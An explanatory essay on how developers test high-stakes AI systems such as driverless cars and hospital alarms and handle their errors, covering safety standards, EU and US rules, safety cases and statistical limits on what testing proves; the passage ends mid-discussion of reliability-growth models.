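# Testing and error handling as duties of developers of high-stakes AI systems

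## High-stakes AI systems and why they are hard to test

AI developers test a system to find its defects before people depend on it, and they build in error handling to limit the harm from defects that testing missed. Engineers developed both practices for ordinary software in aircraft, power stations and medical devices. AI systems now do comparable work, but the older methods are harder to apply to them, though still useful, because much of their behaviour comes from training data rather than rules that a programmer wrote.

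A high-stakes AI system is one whose failure can cause death, injury or other serious harm that is hard to reverse. The stakes depend much more on how a system is used than on how sophisticated it is. The same image-recognition network is low-stakes in a photo album and high-stakes in a car. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), on which many safety analyses build, defines a failure as catastrophic when its harm is orders of magnitude greater than the benefit of correct service. For example, a driverless car that works saves its passenger half an hour of driving, but a single failure can kill someone.

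Driverless cars are the clearest example of learned components inside a machine. A perception network turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects, a planner computes a path, and the controls follow it immediately, with no person in between. In decision support, a person decides how to act on the system's output. A hospital alarm, for example, might score every patient on a ward each hour and alert a nurse when the score suggests that someone is about to deteriorate, so any harm comes through what the nurse does or fails to do. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have no single task, and people use them in ways the developer never chose. The most capable at any given time are called frontier models. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) describes an assistant inside a clinical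 research platform, where a wrong answer about who may join a trial or when a visit is due can put the trial in breach of its protocol.

### One missed obstacle

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a dark sofa that has fallen off a truck and lies in the lane at dusk. The developer trained the car's network on thousands of cars, cyclists and pedestrians but almost no furniture. This gap left a defect in the network, which engineers call a fault. The fault has been dormant since training, but when the sofa comes into camera range, the network labels it as shadow. The car's object list then shows an empty lane, and this wrong internal state is called an error. The planner uses the list, so the car keeps its speed. If the car hits the sofa, the wrong behaviour is visible from outside the system and is called a failure.

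Engineers distinguish faults, errors and failures because a fault does not always cause an error, and an error does not always cause a failure. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never affect anything outside the system. For example, if a network misses a sofa in one camera frame but detects it in the next, no failure follows. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies the same chain to learned components. Limited training data leaves a weakness in the model, a particular input exposes it, and an unsafe action follows only if later processing does not compensate. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), a study of a safety standard for car electronics, concludes that machine learning introduces new kinds of fault, for example in the training set or the network's layout, but no new kind of failure. The failure is still a wrong output for some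 input, as with most software.

### Five steps of error handling

The car can still avoid hitting the sofa even though its network has misread the scene. Error handling covers everything the developer has built for this situation. The system should detect the error, contain it, fall back to something safer, recover and report the error.

Error handling starts with detection. A runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the main one, might compare a car's object list with the raw radar signal and find a solid echo where the list shows empty road. The monitor can also trigger braking for a harmless steel drain cover or miss a sofa in the road. Containment stops the bad object list from spreading further. The monitor marks that stretch of lane as occupied, so the planner never works from a list that shows it as empty.

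The car then needs a fallback, a simpler or safer mode that takes over when the main system cannot be trusted. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, lists fixed rules and simpler baseline models as typical choices. For example, a simple braking rule could bring the car to a stop on the shoulder. Engineers call the safest state a vehicle can reach by itself a minimal risk condition. A draft amendment to UN vehicle rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, uses the term "mitigated risk condition", which is perhaps more accurate because a stopped car is still in some danger. For the hospital alarm, the natural fallback is abstention, where the model gives no score and leaves the assessment to a clinician.

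Recovery brings the system back to normal service. A database can return to a saved state, but a car cannot undo the last forty metres, so it has to rebuild its picture of the road from fresh sensor data and move off once the way is clear. The fault is still in the network, so the car will misread the next sofa it encounters. Removing the fault requires an outside agent, which Avižienis and colleagues count as maintenance. As a last step, the car therefore stores its sensor record and reports the event to the developer, who can add furniture to the training set.

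How much these mechanisms help depends on what Avižienis and colleagues call coverage, the probability that a mechanism works when an error has occurred. With 99% coverage, ten errors in a thousand get through. Coverage falls when the main component and its backup share a weakness. For example, if the developer trained the camera and lidar networks on the same drives, and no sofa appeared in them, both networks may miss a sofa in the lane. Their agreement that the lane is empty is then very weak evidence that it is.

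### What testers check, and against what

Pre-deployment testing means all the checks a developer makes before people outside the development team depend on the system. It consists of verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specified system does what its users need. For example, if the specification for a self-driving car lists only vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians as obstacles, the car can pass verification and still hit a sofa in the road. Validation should reveal that the list is too short.

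Testers also have to know the system's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions it is meant to work in. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft UN rules for driverless cars have manufacturers state the geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. A narrower domain leaves less to test, provided that the car stays inside it. The hospital could restrict its alarm to adults on general wards. A general-purpose model's domain is close to whatever people type, and it is hard to see how a developer would draw the boundary.

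Testers also need a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, call a procedure that does this a test oracle. The oracle for a program that squares numbers is simple, because the output must equal the input times itself. No such formula exists for detecting a sofa in an image. Testers can sometimes use a partial oracle, which checks a known relation between outputs. If the image is mirrored, for example, the detected obstacle should move to the other side, though a network that misses the sofa in both images also passes this test. When no automatic oracle will do, a person has to judge each output, which is slow and expensive. The hospital alarm is even harder to check, because if a nurse responds to it by treating the patient and the patient stays well, nobody can be sure that the alarm was right.

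### Why learned components upset ordinary testing

Alenezi contrasts ordinary software development, which assumes that source code determines behaviour, with learned components, whose behaviour depends jointly on the code, the data and the trained model. I think the assumption about ordinary software is somewhat idealised, even for a payroll program. Barr and colleagues report that most testers in industry have no formal specification to work from, and Avižienis and colleagues call exhaustive testing generally impractical for any system. Learned components make some of these existing problems worse and also introduce new ones.

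The specification is the obvious place to start. Burton takes the requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road" and asks what it leaves open: what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance, how far hidden behind a parked van, and how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. Developers of learned components use examples because nobody can write out the correct output for every input. Burton's substitute is a contract. For every input i that satisfies the assumptions A about the operating conditions, the output M(i) must satisfy the guarantees G:

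A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i)) for all i

No one can prove this for a realistic system, so Burton follows a car-safety standard and replaces it with a probability. P(G | A) must reach some acceptance level AC over the inputs that occur in the operational design domain. This probability depends on how often each input occurs, which nobody knows exactly. For example, a network that handles 99.9% of clear-road scenes and 60% of scenes with debris fails on about 0.14% of all scenes if one in a thousand contains debris. If one in twenty does, the same network fails on about 2.1%, fifteen times as often.

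Reading the code does not help much either. A reviewer can find a division by zero in the program that runs the network, but not the missing sofa, which is a gap in the training data whose effects are spread across many numerical parameters. NIST, the US standards agency, notes in its AI risk framework that many systems contain billions of decision points, and lists difficulty in "determining what to test" among the risks that are new or greater with AI.

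Test results can also become outdated through distribution shift, a difference between the data used to develop a system and the data it encounters in use. If a hospital changes its laboratory equipment or starts admitting older patients, an alarm that passed its tests may fail months later even though its code has not changed. Zhou cites studies in which such shifts significantly degraded clinical prediction models that nobody had recalibrated.

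Retraining is the usual remedy, but it makes a new system. *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper on testing models that predict how scenes evolve, warns that an update can break some cases and fix others while overall accuracy barely changes. If the old network gets 950 of 1,000 test scenes right, and the new one fixes 30 failures but breaks 25 scenes that used to work, the score rises to 955. Whether the car is safer depends on which 25 broke, and the score doesn't show that. Updates to ordinary software can break things too, but a programmer can usually trace the damage to the lines that changed. Zhou points out that when a regulated product relies on a language model, a new version from the model provider can alter the product even if the product's own code stays the same.

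Finally, a wrong output can be harder to notice than a crash because it can look normal. An object list that misses a sofa has the same format as a correct one, and Zhou notes that language models produce fluent answers that are false. A confidence score helps only if it matches the system's actual accuracy. For Burton, this means that about 80% of all objects detected with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

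This changes what it means to pass a test. A participant in the survey for *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026) said that software tests either pass or fail, whereas testing a learned model often means looking at a distribution of results. Alenezi describes release checks as decisions based on samples, with a stated limit δ on the chance of accepting a system that should have failed. Alenezi also concedes that researchers have not yet measured the size of the overall shift from ordinary software development well.

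### Who does what

The developer builds the system and so is best placed to test it, state its operational design domain, design its error handling and correct it later. Deployers, such as the hospital that buys the alarm or the company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis, put the system into use. They decide where it runs and who acts on its outputs, and they can check it on local data that the developer may never have seen. Users, such as the nurse or the passenger, act on the output or are affected by it. They can override the system or report problems, but only if the design lets them and they have reason to doubt the output.

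Regulators set requirements and judge evidence. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted rules for these vehicles in June 2026. Under the rules, manufacturers must show that their cars pose no unreasonable risk and must keep monitoring them on the road. According to Sidley, the main way to do this is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Authorities may respond with audits or demands for more tests. They get involved earlier in the EU, where they approve a vehicle before sale, than in the US, where manufacturers certify their own.

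One organisation can hold two of these roles. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a company that developed its driving system, reviewed its readiness and then monitored it in operation. General-purpose models usually involve more organisations. One company might train the model, another build a medical product on it, and a hospital deploy the product. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. By that definition, a product team with no fallback for the model's errors places a great deal of trust in the model provider, even if nobody decided to do so.

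### How commercial pressure can act

Commercial pressure from revenue, rivals, investors and deadlines can affect decisions about testing and release. It can shorten testing, and the easiest weeks to cut are the last ones, when testers are looking for rare scenes such as the sofa. It can also reduce the number of testers, so that fewer people label images or look into odd results. Managers may accept a failure rate that they would have refused a year earlier. They may also overrule a finding, for example by deciding, after a tester reports the missed sofa, that furniture on the road is rare enough that a fix can wait. Cuts in time or staff leave faults undiscovered, but when managers overrule a finding, somebody already knows about the fault and there may be a record of it.

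None of this requires bad intent. Avižienis and colleagues have a category for faults that developers introduce deliberately but without malice, often because of economic trade-offs, and they observe that people often recognise these as faults only after a failure. Developers also lower requirements for reasons other than money, so a changed threshold proves little unless the reason for the change is known. Avižienis and colleagues give the example of a new US air traffic control system whose original availability requirement was unjustifiably high. The original specification allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, and a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes.

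### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical theory can establish what a given amount of testing would prove under stated assumptions, but not whether those assumptions hold on real roads. Controlled experiments give more direct evidence of cause and effect, because a researcher can plant a known fault and see whether a method finds it. However, planted faults may be easier to find than the ones developers leave by accident.

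Accident investigations can trace a single case from a scheduling decision to the resulting harm. They provide little evidence of how often such decisions lead to harm, because investigators rarely study rushed releases that hurt nobody. Records of systems deployed on roads and in hospital wards do provide incident rates, but these depend on who has to report incidents and how much the system was used, and a low rate may have causes other than testing.

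When pressure leaves no written record, researchers mostly have to ask the people who felt it. They use surveys and interviews, usually with small groups of volunteers. For example, 15 people answered the question in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* about what was missing from its list of quality attributes. Company documents show what a developer has committed to and how it describes its own conduct. Waymo says in its 2020 paper that it acts quickly on safety problems found through monitoring, but an outsider would need the dates on which Waymo found and fixed each problem to know how quickly it acts.

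## What codes, standards and laws require of developers

Developers of high-stakes AI are subject to several kinds of written rules, which differ greatly in how binding they are. A professional code binds engineers who join the society that issues it. A technical standard is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. Statutes bind companies that sell in the markets they cover, and liability law applies once someone has been harmed. Most of these documents nonetheless include the same duties: to test the system before release, design it to handle errors, monitor it after release, and report what goes wrong.

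### Who the EU rules bind, and from when

The EU's AI Act is the broadest of the statutes. It places its heaviest duties on providers (roughly, developers) of "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring or running critical infrastructure. Others are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety check under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The hospital alarm would normally be in this second group because it is a medical device.

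The Annex III duties were due to start in August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later, but the EU postponed both in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason, because companies without standards to follow faced a heavier burden than legislators had expected. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. The duties won't apply to an Annex III system already on the market by 2 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it later. As of December 2026, no developer has to comply with the Act's articles on testing, human oversight and robustness.

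Driverless cars fall almost entirely outside these articles because they are in Section B of Annex I. The amended text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies only a few provisions to Section B products, so car makers mainly follow vehicle law, including the new UN rules. Member states may let developers test such products in real conditions, but only under a plan agreed with the authorities. Machinery also moved to Section B in July. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into the machinery rules instead, so makers of factory robots should end up with much the same duties.

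The amendments also changed what counts as a safety component. A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Under this test alone, a company could avoid the classification by describing an obstacle detector as a comfort feature. A second test mostly prevents this by also covering any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever the provider calls it.

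The law firm Steptoe notes that the July amendments neither suspend nor defer the duties that already apply to general-purpose models.

### Testing before release

The oldest of these rules apply to individual engineers. Two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, adopted a software engineering code in 1998. *Software Engineering Code of Ethics Is Approved*, in Communications of the ACM, contains the full text. Under the code, engineers should not sign off on software unless they have good reason to think that it is safe, does what its specification requires and has passed suitable tests. A separate clause makes them responsible for adequate testing, debugging and review.

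Under the 1998 code, engineers should aim for a reasonable schedule and make sure that the employer and client understand and accept any significant trade-offs. These trade-offs should also be open to users and the public. Both engineers and managers must give realistic estimates of time, staff and quality, and state how uncertain those estimates are. Managers must not ask an engineer to do anything inconsistent with the code or punish anyone for raising ethical concerns. The code does not outright forbid a manager from dropping two weeks of testing on rare road scenes to meet a launch date, but it does forbid hiding the decision, and the engineer cannot sign off without good grounds for believing the car is safe.

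The ACM's newer code covers AI in more detail than the earlier code, but has less on deadlines. Under ACM (2018), computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and mitigate risks in machine learning. If they cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must reassess it often as it evolves in use, or not deploy it. They should also "resist inducements" to neglect the quality of their work, which presumably covers pressure to ship early, though none of the principles mentions a schedule. Both codes are weak because the ACM can discipline its members, but developers of high-stakes systems such as driverless cars do not have to be members.

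Codes leave engineers to judge what testing is "adequate", while safety standards make it depend on the hazard. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, requires engineers to assess each hazard and give the function that controls it a safety integrity level from 1 to 4. A function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at level 1, and less than once in 100 million hours at level 4. These rates apply to random hardware failures. For software, the level determines which design and test techniques the team should use and how independent its assessors should be.

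ISO 26262 adapts the approach to cars. Engineers rate each hazardous event for severity (S, up to 3), exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters (E, up to 4), and controllability, where a higher number means that people are less able to avoid the harm (C, up to 3). The standard's table then gives a level from A to D, and it works out as simple addition:

S + E + C = 10 → D, 9 → C, 8 → B, 7 → A

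A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. If a driverless car cannot detect obstacles at motorway speed, the harm could be fatal (3), cars are on motorways all the time (4), and nobody can step in (3), which makes 10 and level D. With an attentive driver who can usually brake in time, controllability drops to 2 and the level to C. A team could game the method by describing the situation more narrowly. If it writes "sofa in the lane at dusk" for the driverless car, exposure might fall to 1 and the level to A. The standard warns against splitting situations so finely that the level drops.

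ISO 26262's testing techniques are poorly suited to learned components. At level D, the standard highly recommends tests showing that each condition in each decision in the code can change the result by itself. This check is demanding for a braking program full of if-then rules. But a neural network runs much the same arithmetic on every image, so tests could cover nearly all of its code without including an obstacle such as a sofa in the road.

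Later standards address this gap. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but whose design is inadequate for some situation. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The sofa starts out hazardous and unknown, and much of the testing effort goes into finding such scenarios and making them harmless. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both car standards to AI components and sets requirements for how teams specify, collect and check their data. Under it, a reviewer can treat the absence of furniture from the training set as a defect and check for it.

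The AI Act makes testing a legal duty but does not set a pass mark. The European Commission's *Article 9*, which gives the current wording, requires a provider to test before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The maker of the hospital alarm might write down in advance that it must catch 85% of deteriorating patients at least four hours ahead, with at most one false alert per nurse per shift. If the alarm then catches 81%, it fails the test, and the maker cannot lower the target to 80% afterwards, though it could have chosen 80% at the start. The provider must also reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those that remain, and tell deployers what they need to know. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the article does not specify who judges or by what measure.

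The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out detailed commitments for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act bind companies either way. Signatories agree to define in advance which risks they will accept, to evaluate each model against those criteria, usually with independent evaluators as well as their own staff, and to send the EU's AI Office a report by the time of release. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts more weight on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise the results when they release a new model, but the law does not prescribe particular tests. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027.

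The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more practical answer to the problem that retraining makes a new system. Normally, a significant change to a medical device needs a new submission. Under guidance that the agency finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application, describing the intended changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely effects. The maker of the hospital alarm could get advance approval to retrain it every six months on data from recent patients, provided that each version passes the agreed tests. Extending the alarm to children would still need a new submission if the plan did not cover it. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that a provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

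### Designing for errors

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but a provider with no backup can still comply if it achieves resilience another way. "As resilient as possible" is not a level that anyone can test against, and the European Commission's role is only to encourage the development of benchmarks. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) identify legal shortcomings in these provisions in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

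Article 15 specifically requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to deal with feedback loops. Suppose the hospital alarm flags a patient, a nurse steps in and the patient recovers. The patient's records then look like those of someone who was never in danger. An alarm that retrains on those records may learn not to flag similar patients.

Human oversight is the Act's other safeguard. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can monitor, override, and halt "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar control. For a moving machine, this is close to a minimal risk condition. The hospital alarm is easy to stop but harder to leave in a safe state, because nurses could mistake its silence for a sign that every patient is well. The screen would have to show that the alarm is off, and nurses would have to go back to checking patients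 by hand. Providers must also help staff stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, but the article does not require proof that a nurse with forty alerts a shift can resist it.

IEC 61508 relies more on keeping safety functions separate from the main system. For example, a boiler with a complicated controller can have a simple, independent device that shuts it down when the pressure gets too high, and most of the safety argument rests on that device. The standard's 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at integrity levels 2 to 4. Engineers can still put a learned component in the main system, as long as something simpler guards it. This works well where a simple rule can detect danger, as with pressure, but such a rule is much harder to write for recognising an object such as a sofa.

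When one company builds on another's model, error handling also depends on what the two tell each other. Under the amended Act, a company that turns another's AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The original provider must then share known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. A company that builds a medical assistant on that system would then have to find its failure modes without the original provider's help.

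### Watching and reporting

Developers remain responsible for a system after release under almost all of these documents. The 1998 code says engineers should treat maintenance as seriously as new development and disclose dangers to the appropriate people or authorities. The ACM's code says it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", after careful assessment, if leaders do not act on a risk. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, calls for developers to track measurements during use that would show whether their safety assumptions still hold. The AI Act requires each provider of a high-risk system to have a monitoring plan, and the Commission must provide a template for it by 2 September 2027.

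Reporting rules set deadlines, mostly in days. The table includes those in the European Commission's *Article 73*.

| Rule | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Start date unclear |
| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | 15 days | 10 days for a death; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 2 for critical infrastructure | In use by signatories |
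| California SB 53 (frontier models) | 15 days | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act (frontier models) | 72 hours | None | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| FDA device reporting | 30 days for a death or serious injury | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect the public | In force |

Article 73's start date is unclear. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists postponed dates for parts of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in Chapter III, and they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. On a natural reading, the duty to report exists but does not yet cover any systems. Guidance might settle the point. The European Commission released draft guidance and a reporting template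 for consultation when it still expected the rules to apply from August 2026.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate the incident without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. This restriction is important for learned components, because a team that retrains an alarm after it misses a patient may destroy the evidence of the fault while fixing it, unless it has kept the old version.

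Under Article 73, manufacturers of medical devices must report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law already makes them report deaths and serious injuries. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act itself sets no deadline in days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says reports are due "without undue delay" and adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This matters because a developer who fears that a report will be treated as a confession has a reason to decide that an incident was not serious.

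### How a safety case works

A developer can meet every requirement of a standard and still have an unsafe product, especially when the technology is newer than the standard. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for autonomous systems with machine learning, describe a trend from detailed conformance towards rules that set a goal and leave developers to show how they have met it. One of their examples, UL 4600, requires the developer to write a safety case but doesn't prescribe a technology or an acceptable accident rate.

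A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the car stops for obstacles in its lane". Evidence is a fact that bears on the claim, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A claim like "the car is safe" is too vague for any test to support, so the developer breaks it down into claims specific enough to check. Bloomfield and colleagues also call for side claims, which justify each step of this breakdown.

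Here is a small case for the car and the sofa, with invented numbers:

- **Top claim:** on city streets, in daylight and at dusk, the car is acceptably safe around stationary obstacles.
- **More exact claim:** it hits such an obstacle less than once in 40 million kilometres.
- **Evidence from road surveys:** the car meets an obstacle in its lane once every 10,000 kilometres.
- **Evidence from tests:** the camera network misses 1 obstacle in 100, and a separate lidar network misses 1 in 50.
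- **Argument:** the car hits an obstacle only if both networks miss it.

The calculation is then

1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/50 = 1/50,000,000

or one collision in 50 million kilometres, which meets the target. The multiplication needs a side claim, however: the lidar network must do as well on the obstacles that the camera network missed as it does on obstacles in general.

Reviewers then look for what Bloomfield and colleagues call defeaters, reasons why a claim might fail. An undercutting defeater removes the grounds for believing a claim without showing it to be false. Suppose a reviewer notices that the developer trained both networks on the same drives, none of which included furniture. The lidar network might then miss half of the obstacles that the camera network misses. The result becomes

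1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 1/2,000,000

or one collision in 2 million kilometres, twenty times the permitted rate, although every test result in the case is still correct. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a trial in which the car drove into a sofa. The developer might answer the first by testing the lidar network specifically on objects that the camera network missed, or by adding a braking rule that uses raw radar. Either way the case gains new claims and new evidence. Reviewers can go further and write a counter-case, which argues that the car is unsafe.

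The structure does not settle how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as a research topic, and in practice people mostly judge whether the remaining doubts are small enough. General-purpose models make this harder because, as Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, traditional cases assume a fixed design, a full specification and known ways to fail. Developers of large models discover some capabilities only after training and often have no correct answer to test against, so they argue that the model is no worse than whatever people used before. This claim is weaker than it sounds if nobody ever checked the earlier method. Suppliers also update their models, so Lee and colleagues recommend that developers continually revise the case using tests and monitoring,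 which is sensible but expensive.

### Who checks the work

Under the AI Act, providers assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses. Makers of some Annex I products can also do without an outside assessor, but only if they have applied official standards that cover all of the Act's high-risk requirements. The delay in writing those standards affects both who checks compliance and when the duties start. The AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, and it can carry out inspections.

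In the United States, outside checks on frontier developers are so far largely voluntary, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments signed on 29 September 2026.

### Liability after harm

Liability rules determine who pays when a product injures someone, but they rarely specify which tests a developer must run. After an injury, courts review what the developer did. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless.

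Proving this for a neural network could be close to impossible, so the directive makes it easier in several ways. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect, or the causal link, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. A defect is also presumed if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. Claimants cannot rely on a breach of Article 9 or 15 of the AI Act until those articles apply, which the Act's postponement has delayed.

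The directive also extends responsibility beyond release. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product was still under the manufacturer's control. A developer that knows its cars misread furniture and sends out no fix cannot defend itself by saying that nobody knew of the problem at launch. In most member states, manufacturers can still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Lawyers will probably dispute how far this protects a developer who could have found a fault with more testing.

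American law is developing case by case. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible in August 2025 for a fatal crash in 2019. The driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, and was reaching for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, which amounts to not enforcing its operational design domain.

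The other case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned the suicide of a 14-year-old chatbot user. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed where they were about the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the design was defective. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it shows that chatbot developers cannot count on having such claims dismissed at the start.

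### Do process rules reward paperwork?

Many of these rules require a process and a record of it, and critics object that companies will become good at producing records. A provider under Article 9 picks its own metrics and thresholds, runs its own tests and files the results, so it can choose an easy test. Zhou notes that guidance from the FDA and other bodies describes what teams must demonstrate but not how to test for it, which allows a team to document a weak test thoroughly. Safety cases are vulnerable too, because the people who write them usually want the product approved. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of a British military aircraft, which killed 14 people, found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

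The objection is right that a completed document proves little about the product, but some records are better evidence than others. A summary that a team writes after testing can present almost any result as a success. If the team sets and dates a threshold before testing, lowering it later leaves a trace. A manager who dismisses a reviewer's defeater (a reason to doubt a safety claim) leaves one too. Without such records, an investigator can't tell after a crash whether the developer was unlucky or reckless. Regulating results alone is also hard, because the first clear result may be a death.

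The reply works only if someone with a reason to be critical reads the record. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court can order the record disclosed to such a person, but only after someone has been hurt. Before then, the hospital will know that the alarm catches 81% of deteriorating patients, because Article 15 requires the maker to state its accuracy in the instructions, but the hospital has no general right to learn that the original target was 85%.

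## How much safety a test can prove

Under Article 9 of the AI Act, a developer sets a threshold and tests against it. The number of tests needed to show that a system meets the threshold depends mostly on how rare failures have to be. A few hundred tests can support a claim that a system fails at most once in a hundred uses. Showing that failures are as rare as fatal crashes takes so many tests that developers usually have to combine testing with other evidence or stronger assumptions.

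### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through n tests without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If this chance is 5% or less, a tester who sees n clean tests can reasonably rule out a failure rate as high as p:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so taking logarithms gives

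n ≥ ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

To show with 95% confidence that the hospital alarm misses fewer than 1 in 100 deteriorating patients, a tester must test it on about 300 such patients and find no misses. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Even then, the tester can't claim that the alarm never misses anyone. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand with a seminal discussion of this point in 1983.

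"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were p or higher, a clean record this long would occur at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe, because that chance also depends on how likely the system was to be safe before the tests. The rule assumes that the tests resemble real use, that the system stays the same throughout, and that the tester notices every failure.

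A widely cited RAND Corporation study applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile and the test requires 3/p, or about 275 million, miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance. A fleet as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over those miles, and even a fleet twice as safe would have only about a 22% chance of having none. If the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, and the developer has to show that they are safer despite some deaths, RAND's estimate rises to about 5 billion miles.

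Developers can test a chatbot much faster than a car, but people also use chatbots far more. Showing that a chatbot gives a harmful answer less than once in a million uses takes about 3 million tests without a harmful answer, which is expensive but possible. But at a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million would mean 1,000 harmful answers daily. To show that the chatbot gives fewer than one a day, the developer would need 3 billion such tests, and a person or a program would have to judge every answer.

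### One failure in a billion missions

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, starts from a typical requirement for life-critical systems: a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. This implies an average of about 10¹⁰ hours between failures, or about 1.1 million years of testing on a single copy before the first expected failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait is still 114 years, and budgets rarely allow more than ten copies. Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the test stops at the first failure, and a single failure is weak evidence about the rate. The rule of three would require 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure.

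Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait with reliability-growth models. Testers run the program until it fails, fix the bug, and repeat. They then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and use it to predict how reliable the program is after the latest fix. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure rate fell from 0.98 per input to about 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. A fitted line implied that each fix divided the rate by about four:

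ln(p) = 0.236 − 1.415 × (bug number)

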